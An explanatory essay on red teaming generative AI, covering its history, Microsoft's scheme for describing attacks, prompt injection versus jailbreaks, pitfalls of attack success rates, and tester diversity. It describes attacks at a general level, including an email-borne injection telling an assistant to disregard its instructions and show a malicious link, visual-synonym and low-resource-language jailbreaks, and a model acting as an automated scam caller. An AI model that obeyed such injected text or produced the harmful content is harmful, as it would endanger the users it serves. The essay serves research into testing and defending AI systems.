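# Lessons from red teaming generative AI at scale: who tests, what they try, how often, and what changes as a result

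## What red teaming is and which teams have drawn lessons from it

Red teaming means testing a plan, an organisation or a machine by acting as its opponent. When the target is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, testers write to it as an attacker or a confused or unhappy customer might, and record where it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary (NIST, 2025) defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort" that often uses adversarial methods to find flaws, including behaviour nobody foresaw and openings for misuse. Several companies that build generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, now have teams for this work and have published what they learned.

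*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. Computer security later adopted the term and the method. By the same account, the National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. A red team in computer security attacks its client's computers with the client's permission and then explains how it got in. The team that defends the computers is called the blue team.

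### What changed when the target became a generative model

Conventional software generally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who has found a flaw can reproduce it at will. A generative model draws its outputs partly at random. Microsoft's AI Red Team warned in guidance published in 2023 that a prompt may do no harm on the first attempt and succeed on a later one. If a prompt obtains a forbidden answer in one try out of fifty, and the tries are independent, a single try will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 87 per cent for a hundred tries. A patient attacker can easily make that many, so a tester who records a pass after one try has learned very little. Google says that attacking AI is closer to social engineering, the art of talking people into giving away access, than to running a reproducible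 exploit.

The failures also became more varied. A traditional red team looks for break-ins and their consequences, such as stolen data or passwords. A generative model can do damage without a break-in, by producing stereotypes, praise of violence or confident falsehoods. Microsoft groups harms from such content under the heading "responsible AI", and its team looks for them alongside security flaws. This combined approach came from a merger of two groups, which Ray describes in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in 2024. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar had assembled a conventional group of security experts, while Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who studied whether generative technology could harm people, intentionally or not. The two groups joined and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national-security specialist, among others.

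### Model, system, jailbreak, prompt injection, mitigation

Much of the confusion about red-team results comes from not distinguishing the model from the system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as the trained algorithm that makes predictions or decisions, and a system as one or more models together with the data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces around them. GPT-4 is a model, and Bing Chat, the search assistant Microsoft built on it, is a system. Microsoft's testers worked first on GPT-4 alone and then on the whole search product. Testing the model early shows developers what it can do and how people might misuse it, but only testing the system covers the product's own filters and its connections to other software.

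A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone else plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads that material for the user. According to NIST, this works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so it cannot reliably distinguish text it should summarise from instructions it should obey. The flaw resembles SQL injection, known for decades, in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into a form.

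Usage of the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" is not settled. NIST calls the planted kind of injection "indirect" and also recognises a direct kind, in which the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions. An earlier version of its taxonomy put jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The 2025 glossary instead defines a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack". The distinction matters in practice because a jailbreak tests whether a refusal holds, whereas an injected instruction may look harmless (forward this message, show this link). A model that refuses every harmful request can still follow it.

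A mitigation is any change that makes a failure rarer or less harmful. Developers can change the model itself, usually by training it further, or change the system around it. Microsoft's examples of system changes include adding classifiers that flag harmful content, revising the model's standing instructions, and limiting how far a conversation can drift. The company advises using several layers of mitigation at once, as security engineers do against phishing.

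### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

The fullest account of a company's red teaming comes from Microsoft's team. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) set out a five-part scheme for describing problems ranging from data theft to unkind replies. In their example, an assistant summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text that instructs the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and display a malicious link.

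| Component | What it covers | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates | A scammer, who never opens the assistant |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods used, and the steps needed to reproduce it | A prompt injection delivered by email |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model's difficulty in telling instructions from the user's data |
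| Impact | The harm that follows | Depends on the link: stolen data, for instance, or malware on the user's computer |

The terms "tactics" and "techniques" come from computer security. Where possible, the team matches each one to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks, or in MITRE ATLAS, its counterpart for machine learning. Weakness and impact have separate entries because they call for different repairs. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a technique called "spotlighting", which addresses the weakness by helping a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. It also describes narrow permissions, which limit the impact of a successful injection, and neither measure replaces the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one attack may exploit several weaknesses and that one weakness may need several mitigations. The red team only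 identifies the risks, and the product teams supply the mitigations.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but the paper recommends starting there. Testers first ask what harm a product could do in the setting where people will use it, then work backwards to how an adversary might cause it. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records, and the second use deserves more of a tester's time. Starting from a favourite attack technique would not reveal that difference.

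The actor in the scheme need not intend harm. Microsoft's testers play characters that range, in Ray's description, from a teenager pulling a prank to a known adversary trying to steal data, and they also play the typical chatbot user with no such aims. One of the paper's case studies, as Microsoft (2025) summarises it, examines how chatbots respond to users in distress. OpenAI has also seen failures that don't require a malicious user. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech features found cases in which the model unintentionally produced speech that imitated the user's own voice.

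Failures that ordinary users cause without trying to matter when a product is widely used. A failure that occurs in one of every million innocent conversations will happen about ten times a day in a product that handles ten million conversations daily.

### A failure outside the model

Another of Microsoft's case studies concerns a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common software component for handling video files. That version had a well-known security flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a company's server send requests for them, including to internal machines they could not otherwise reach. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, an attacker could potentially have gained access to internal resources and higher privileges by uploading a malicious video file.

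In this scheme, the system is the video application, the weakness is an old piece of software, and the impact is unauthorised access. No amount of safety training would have fixed the weakness, and a tester who only sent prompts to the model would not have found it.

Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that traditional security exploits "still rule", and Google's red team reports that the vast majority of AI-related security issues appear only after developers have built a model into a product and given it the ability to act. Both statements come from people with long experience, but neither is a published count, so it is unclear how typical the video application is. The case is still a reason not to have AI specialists test the model while nobody with a security background examines the rest of the product. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues on similar grounds that AI red teaming is a specialised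 branch of computer-security red teaming, and cites a systematic review which found that the two communities work mostly separately.

### The teams and their experience

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, when it mostly tested older kinds of machine-learning model. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. According to SC Media, 45 per cent of the products were applications and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins (add-ons that extend what an application can do) and 15 per cent copilots, Microsoft's name for its assistants. About three quarters were therefore systems rather than models alone.

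The pace has risen since. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts 67 operations in 2024, and the 2026 report counts more than 100 in 2025. If all these figures use the same unit, probably more than half of the operations behind the 2025 paper took place in 2024, so the paper's lessons draw more on recent work than on the team's earlier history. Even a hundred operations a year cover only part of what the company makes. Microsoft conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The central team, which works independently of the product teams, tests the systems and models with the highest risk, and product teams test their own work with tools and guidance from the specialists.

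OpenAI's published experience is mainly with external testers. It has used them for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, after more preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex. Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for the practice: finding new risks, stress-testing existing mitigations, adding expertise the company lacks, and getting an assessment from people with less stake in the result. OpenAI describes this testing in the "system cards" it publishes for its models, including those for GPT-4 and o1.

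Anthropic began red teaming in mid-2022, before it released its assistant Claude, by asking crowdworkers to attack a model in whatever ways they saw fit. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (June 2024) lists the methods it had come to use, including work with outside experts on subjects such as child safety and biological weapons, testing in several languages, attacks written by other models, attacks through images, and public events with thousands of volunteers. The post also explains why it is hard to compare the safety of any two companies' products from their red-team results. Developers may use different techniques against the same threat, or the same technique in different ways.

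Google published its first report on its AI Red Team in July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *How Google’s AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023). The report, by Fabian and Crisp, covers attacks such as extracting or poisoning a model's training data, and includes a chapter of lessons and another on working with traditional red teams.

Some outsiders think these programs are too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the products, users and institutions around them. Microsoft's product mix partly answers this complaint, at least for Microsoft. Their other complaint is harder to answer. They want red teams to ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, much as military red teams originally challenged plans before anyone carried them out. It is too late to ask this when testing a finished product,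 and the examples that companies have published are overwhelmingly of things already built.

### The lessons the companies report

Bullwinkel and colleagues distil their experience into eight lessons:

1. Understand what the system can do and where people will apply it.
2. Attackers do not need to compute gradients, that is, to calculate from a model's internals which input will break it. Simple methods often work as well.
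3. Red teaming is not benchmarking, which means scoring models on a fixed set of test inputs.
4. Automation can help cover more of the risks. Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, for the purpose.
5. The human element is crucial.
6. Responsible-AI harms turn up everywhere but are hard to measure.
7. Language models make old security risks worse and bring new ones with them.
8. Nobody will ever finish the job of securing AI systems.

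Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's external assessments, reached similar conclusions in a talk that OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) summarises. The agreement is some evidence for these conclusions, because Microsoft and OpenAI sell different products and use different mixes of testers, but it is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide. Both companies are describing their own work and have an interest in appearing careful, and neither bases its lessons on a comparison between red-teamed products and similar products that were not red-teamed. Microsoft's paper supports its eight lessons with five case studies that the team chose from its own operations.

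Four recommendations recur in this material. Companies should use testers with varied expertise, languages and backgrounds, and have them try different kinds of attack. They should automate part of the work to cover more ground, but leave judgements that need specialist or cultural knowledge to people. They should keep testing after release, because products change and attackers find new methods. And they should make testing part of development by fixing the problems testers find and then testing again, a routine Microsoft calls a break-fix cycle.

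## What a red-team finding shows and what a benchmark shows

When a tester gets a chatbot to produce something dangerous, the tester has shown that the failure exists. One transcript doesn't show how often it happens to other people or whether a rival product does worse. Measuring that takes many trials, a fixed rule for counting them, and some idea of whose use of the product they represent. Microsoft's lesson that red teaming is not benchmarking is based on this difference between finding a failure and measuring it.

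Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on such models, advises red teams to make clear in their reports that individual examples are not "a metric for the pervasiveness of that harm". The guide recommends a first round of manual red teaming to produce a list of harms before measuring those harms systematically. In 2024, Microsoft described a routine in which its red team passed each issue to a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluated how much of a threat it might be.

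In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call a red-team finding an "existence proof". One success refutes the claim that a system never gives out a certain kind of information, but a week of failed attempts does not prove it, because the testers may have tried the wrong things or tried them too few times.

### Harms that no benchmark has defined yet

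Bullwinkel and colleagues argue against relying on benchmarks because a benchmark's writers must first decide what counts as harm. New models have abilities those writers had no reason to consider, and people can misuse those abilities in new ways. A model can therefore pass every existing safety benchmark and still be dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the danger also depends on where people use the model, which the writers of a general-purpose benchmark cannot anticipate.

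In a study of automated scams, a red team suspected that a recent language model might be better than earlier chatbots at persuading people to do risky things. The team got the model to accept the role of a scammer, gave it information about persuasion, and connected it to ordinary speech software so that it could listen to a person and answer aloud in a natural voice. This produced a working prototype of a scam caller that could run without a human operator. A benchmark made of written questions and answers would probably have missed this, since much of the danger came from combining the model with tools that were harmless on their own.

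The same study is worth very little as a measurement. It showed that someone could build such a system, but not how many people would hand over money or whether this model was more persuasive than a competitor's or a human caller. Answering those questions would require an experiment with volunteers and a comparison group.

The premises of Microsoft's argument are hard to dispute, but they support only the modest conclusion that benchmarks alone are not enough. Showing that red teams reliably find new harms before attackers do would need a different kind of evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues would still keep benchmarks. They grant that a common set of inputs makes it easy to compare several models, that red teaming takes far more human effort, and that a red team's finding can be the basis for a new benchmark.

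### What remains unknown after a harmful output

Suppose a tester has a harmful answer on the screen. Bullwinkel and colleagues list three things that the tester still doesn't know.

A red-team finding doesn't show how likely the model was to give the answer the tester got. The same prompt might not have produced that answer on another try, and a slightly different wording might have produced it more often or never.

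A red-team finding also doesn't show why the model failed. Researchers understand the inner workings of large models poorly, so the tester can't say which other prompts would have the same effect. A developer who blocks only the reported prompt may leave many similar prompts that still work.

The last question is whether the answer counts as harm at all. That is rarely in doubt for working malicious software, but it is for a stereotype, a dark joke or advice to a distressed person. In those cases, two careful testers with different written policies will count different numbers of failures in the same transcripts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. It concludes that people construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics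 rather than finding it ready-made in the model.

In Microsoft's other case study, by contrast, the testers could name the faulty version of an outdated video component, explain the flaw and reproduce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that this is usually true of traditional security flaws, and that their severity is usually straightforward to assess.

### What fifty tries can show

Microsoft's test of an image generator partly addresses the first unknown. The testers checked whether the generator reproduced gender stereotypes by writing prompts that described people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

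The repetition matters because one picture of a male boss and a female secretary cannot establish bias. A generator that chose each person's gender by coin toss would produce that combination a quarter of the time. Fifty pictures can show a pattern. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 50 bosses were men, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the generator's true rate of male bosses would run from about 67 to 89 per cent. That range is wide, but it excludes an even split, so a tester could report the imbalance with some confidence.

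Fifty tries are much less useful for finding a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1 per cent of tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, so a team would miss it about three times in five.

If a team sees no failures in 50 tries, the true failure rate, p, could still be as high as about 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The usual way to find this limit is to solve (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives the rate at which 50 tries would produce no failures only 5 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of tries gives a quick approximation.

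| Tries per prompt | Chance of seeing a 1% failure at least once | Highest true rate still plausible after no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If people use a feature 10,000 times a day in the way the prompt describes, a 1 per cent failure rate means 100 failures a day. The clean run of 50 could not rule out a rate of 5.8 per cent, which would mean 580 failures a day.

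All of this assumes that the tries resemble the use in question, and a red team's tries usually don't, because testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. If 30 per cent of those prompts succeed, that doesn't mean ordinary customers will see failures 30 per cent of the time, or even 1 per cent. Microsoft's 50 runs avoid part of this problem because they estimate a rate for one stated prompt, not for customers in general.

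*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which trying each request only once missed harmful answers that repeated tries found. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, without any jailbreak. When they asked each request once, none of their three scoring methods recorded a harmful answer. They then asked each request 100 times in the same words, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. The strictest scoring method found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42 per cent. The model is old and small, and the researchers did not repeat the whole experiment, so the exact figures may not hold for current products.

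### Attack success rate and why two rates may not compare

The figure that researchers most often quote when they compare models or attacks is the attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attacks that achieve their aim. In practice, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, researchers usually count goals, such as getting help to build a fraudulent website, and treat a goal as met if any of several tries at it succeeds:

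attack success rate = goals met at least once within K tries ÷ goals attempted

Somebody has to choose the goals, K, the judge who decides when a goal has been met, and the attacker's access. Changing any of these can change the rate a lot, even if the model stays the same.

The number of tries can account for most of the difference between two attacks' success rates. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, succeeded on 89 per cent of goals against a version of Llama 2. An older method, which uses the model's internals to compute a disruptive string of characters, reached 31 per cent. But the first method could pick the best of 392 responses per goal, while the second had only one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would score 98 per cent if given 392 tries per goal and 1 per cent if given one.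 Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be invalid however many patients the trial had.

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline of asking plainly once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same 160 requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 per cent on that model, and most had scored below 60. The two teams used different judges, so these numbers are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks seems to have come from the retries.

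Nguyen and colleagues found that a change of this kind could reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent of goals, compared with 32 per cent for an attack that wraps it in science fiction. The researchers then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the science fiction attack five responses per goal instead of one. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 per cent, and the science fiction attack's rose to 66 per cent.

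Even with equal numbers of tries, an average can hide how the failures are spread. Suppose two models each fail on 1 per cent of single tries across 100 harmful requests. Model A always answers one request and never answers the rest, while model B has a 1 per cent chance of answering any of them. With one try per request, both have an expected score of 1 per cent. With 49 tries per request, A still scores 1 per cent, but B scores about 39. An ordinary user who asks once runs the same risk with either model, but a patient attacker would much prefer B. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they reran Huang's experiment. As they raised the randomness setting, the single-try success rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries climbed. This happened because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to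 a small one.

The goals may be badly chosen. Chu and colleagues' list of supposedly forbidden requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not obviously break any rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests under "political activities" against OpenAI's usage policy of the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A model that answers allowed requests gets a higher attack success rate even though it is behaving properly.

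The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases or another AI model, and the result can depend on which is used. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases according to a program that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The success rate was 2.7 per cent according to an AI model that assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. AI judges also make mistakes, which can favour one product over another even if the judge is equally accurate overall on both.

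Testers' access is the easiest of these differences to overlook. Anyone who can download a model can run an attack that needs its internals, but outsiders cannot run that attack directly on a product they reach only through a website. Companies also give testers different systems to attack. According to Anthropic, its outside experts sometimes test the version of Claude that customers use and sometimes test non-commercial versions with a different set of protections. A success rate measured on one version is weak evidence of the rate on another.

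Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers who publish attack success rates to define what the rate is meant to estimate, check that the requests really are violations, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. Nguyen and colleagues would add a curve showing how success grows with the number of tries, which would distinguish a model that keeps refusing from one that refuses only the first time. Chouldechova and all five colleagues work at Microsoft, so their criticism comes from inside a company with a large red team of its own.

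### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made an earlier and broader criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They asked whether red teaming deserved the weight that politicians and companies were placing on it, shortly after a US executive order had mentioned it eight times. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

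"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" draws on a survey of 104 research papers and six publicly described exercises. Five were tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. All six date from 2023 or earlier. The exercises differed in almost every respect. Some organisations ran a single round and others ran several. Some looked for a particular danger, such as help with weapons, while others told testers to find anything "harmful". Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whatever was easy to provoke, so harder problems may have gone untested. Two of the expert efforts lasted six or seven months.

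Disclosure was just as uneven. Organisations published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one. None gave the complete cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led an organisation to withhold the model. The organisations described repairs, but often in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues suspected a conflict of interest, because an internal team may never recommend stopping a release, and an external team willing to recommend it usually lacks the power to stop it.

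The paper is less critical of red teaming than its most quoted phrase suggests. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they found that in all six cases it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This finding supports Microsoft's claim about discovery. They object to treating a discovery exercise with unstated scope and unpublished results as an assurance that a product is safe.

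The companies had already conceded part of this. Anthropic (2022) wrote that the research community lacked shared norms and best practices for red teaming, and in June 2024 Anthropic asked governments to fund technical standards and set up a certification process for testing organisations. It also wanted governments to encourage companies to tie red teaming to clear conditions for scaling up or releasing new models, which bears on the complaint that no finding had ever stopped a release. Microsoft's planning guide says that red teaming cannot replace systematic measurement. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the lack of standards, but they differ over whether the exercises are worth much in the meantime. The six cases support the companies on that point, because every exercise found something.

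### How far later practice has answered it

Progress was slow at first. After a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry, *How to improve AI red teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that evaluation methods still lagged behind the pace of change in AI. The inconsistency that Feffer and colleagues described also persists. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' professional backgrounds still shape whether they see red teaming as open exploration or as sorting a model's responses into fixed categories.

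In May 2026 Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. The American agreement covers joint work on more systematic and reproducible adversarial testing, with shared data and procedures. The critics wanted this kind of standard, but so far it is only planned.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) presents a shared test from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks for the industry. Its authors include employees of Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. They put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques, and had the same judges score both sets of answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent. Because each request was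 tested both ways, the difference of 7.57 percentage points is a better measure of the attacks' effect than a success rate alone.

The judges gave each answer two marks, one for whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gave practical help. An answer can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it, and a single mark would hide that. Maple and colleagues needed their own rule because they found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some earlier studies counted any answer that was not a refusal, while others counted only answers that fulfilled the harmful request. This difference was one reason the team could not always reproduce published success rates.

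The percentages should not be read as the risk to an ordinary user, because the team chose requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered unsafely. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may only have failed to understand the disguised requests. The benchmark leaves out long conversations and models that use tools. It also leaves out all closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. The benchmark is a serious answer to Feffer and colleagues' complaint about method, but someone choosing between the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still cannot use it to compare them.

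Closed models do appear in a comparison by Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 24 November 2026) describes a scoring method for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. A grader first rates how malicious the request looks, without having seen the answer, because a request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous. The grader then rates how much closer the answer brought the user to doing damage, based on what the user would still have to supply. The two ratings together determine the severity. A working program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, so a model cannot get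 a perfect score by refusing everything.

This addresses part of the third unknown on Microsoft's list, because graders start with a written rule for what counts as harm. Scale also reports results for six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. The worst, a model anyone can download, gave a harmful answer to 44 per cent of them. Every leading closed model stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two were below 1 per cent. With that many prompts, the margin of error on a 1 per cent rate is only about half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap.

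The choice of prompts and the judge might still explain some of the difference between models. The judge was an AI model that marked each answer as a violation or not, rather than grading severity as the post recommends. Each test was also a single question and answer, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that its method can detect the differences.

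## Diversity of testers: expertise, language and culture

The results of a red-team exercise depend partly on who chooses the prompts and who decides which answers count as failures. Companies that publish advice on red teaming recommend a diverse team. A team can be diverse in at least four ways, and may be diverse in one but not the others. For example, a team of security engineers from fifty countries might still overlook bad medical advice.

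### What different testers add

Professional expertise lets a tester judge whether an answer is correct and how much damage it could do. In several operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues called on specialists to assess material that neither the team nor an AI judge could evaluate. Expertise also helps a tester know where to look. Finding the flaw in Microsoft's video application, for example, required knowing how servers handle uploaded files.

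Testers who know a language and culture can recognise prejudices that a foreigner would miss. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together testers from nine Asian countries to look for bias in language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), questions that sounded complimentary were particularly effective at eliciting bias. Models gave biased answers when testers asked which Chinese city was the richest, or which South Korean province had the prettiest people.

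Personal background includes age, sex, race, religion and disability, and the experiences that go with them. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) asked people to judge conversations in which a tester had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech about a particular group. Members of that group saw a violation in 50 per cent of cases, while other judges saw one in 41 per cent.

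Whether testers work inside or outside the company affects what they take for granted. Outside testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past the defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", roughly, innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Insiders can also find attacks that outsiders miss. In 2022 Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attacks from crowdworkers, but its staff still found a type that was missing from the collection. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) explains that the staff had asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it did.

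### The argument for a wider team

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People notice failures in matters they know about.
2. A company's staff know only part of what its users know and do.
3. A team that includes other kinds of people will therefore find failures that the staff would miss.

The argument for more diverse testers needs two further assumptions. The first is that a model's failures differ from one field, language or group to another. If they did not, the staff could find all of them by testing what they already knew. The second is that the new testers get a chance to use what they know, since a nurse told to extract passwords adds little that an engineer would not.

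Some evidence suggests that what testers notice depends on what they know. Ganguli and colleagues saw crowdworkers ask a model how to make explosives and drugs, but doubted that the workers could tell whether the answers would work. None of the workers attacked the model's ability to write code, although its training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that experts might have tried this. They also acknowledged that they could have mentioned it in the instructions, so lack of knowledge is only one possible explanation.

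The premise that company staff test from a narrow range of perspectives is easy to accept, partly because companies say so themselves. In June 2024, Anthropic wrote that most of its red teaming took place in English, typically from the perspective of people in the United States. Its users were less concentrated in one language and country.

Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from three red-team exercises with conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory, and sorted them into 20 groups by content. About 30 per cent of the users' flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1 per cent of the conversations in Google DeepMind's exercise and even smaller shares in Anthropic's crowdworker data and the data from the DEF CON event. This suggests that testers spend little time on some of the things that bother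 users most. However, users may flag an answer because it is unhelpful rather than harmful, so the difference does not show how many dangers the red teams missed.

Google DeepMind deliberately recruited a mixed group of testers, and the DEF CON event was open to the public. Neither group's testing matched the users' complaints much more closely than that of Anthropic's crowd. In the DeepMind exercise, this is probably because the organisers assigned each tester a rule to break and often a group to target. Recruiting different people will not reveal different problems if they all have the same narrow task.

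### How OpenAI chose its testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI matches testers to a product. Staff first consider what they expect the model to do well, what has gone wrong before and how people will probably use it. They then ask who might suffer which harm and who might cause it, and use the answers to decide which experts to invite.

OpenAI looks for different expertise depending on the model being tested. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it looked for people with experience of misleading images and of bias in how pictures represent people. OpenAI also considers education, gender, age, location and languages when it chooses a group of testers.

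Staff choose the first list of subjects, so they will tend to recruit experts for dangers they already suspect. OpenAI tries to compensate by letting outsiders widen the list and, in exploratory work, by giving them open-ended instructions. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. GPT-4's testers discovered that it could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read. These cases show that the testers were useful, but Ahmad and colleagues do not report what a team of OpenAI employees would have found in the same time, so it is unclear whether the testers' diversity was the reason.

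### A chatbot and a user in distress

In Microsoft's case study of users in distress, testers played someone who had lost a loved one, someone looking for mental-health advice, or someone who said they intended to harm themselves, and held long conversations with chatbots. The testers were not trying to defeat a safety measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer to an innocent user is probably worse than the same answer to a user who worked to get it.

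A security engineer can play the part of a grieving person but may not know which replies would make things worse. Sympathy might comfort one user and encourage another to rely on the chatbot instead of seeking help. The red team therefore worked with Microsoft Research and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. The guidelines, still unfinished when the paper appeared in January 2025, had three parts:

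- **Scenario:** what a tester needs to know to set up a realistic conversation.
- **System behaviours:** examples that help a tester distinguish acceptable replies from risky ones.
- **Associated user impact:** the harm that might follow, graded by severity.

The experts mainly helped by defining what counts as a failure, which testers must do before they can count failures. The case is a good reason to consult experts, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the chatbots performed or whether the guidelines changed anyone's verdicts.

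### Does safety carry over from one language to another?

One simple argument for multilingual testers is that a model trained to be safe in English will be unsafe in other languages. Phi-3.5, Microsoft's family of small language models, was a good test of this. The models worked in several languages, but Microsoft had done the later stage of their training, which includes safety training, only in English. The red team tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

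The refusals and jailbreak resistance that the models learned in safety training "transferred surprisingly well" to the other three languages. An English-speaking team would therefore have found much of what there was to find about refusals, at least for these models.

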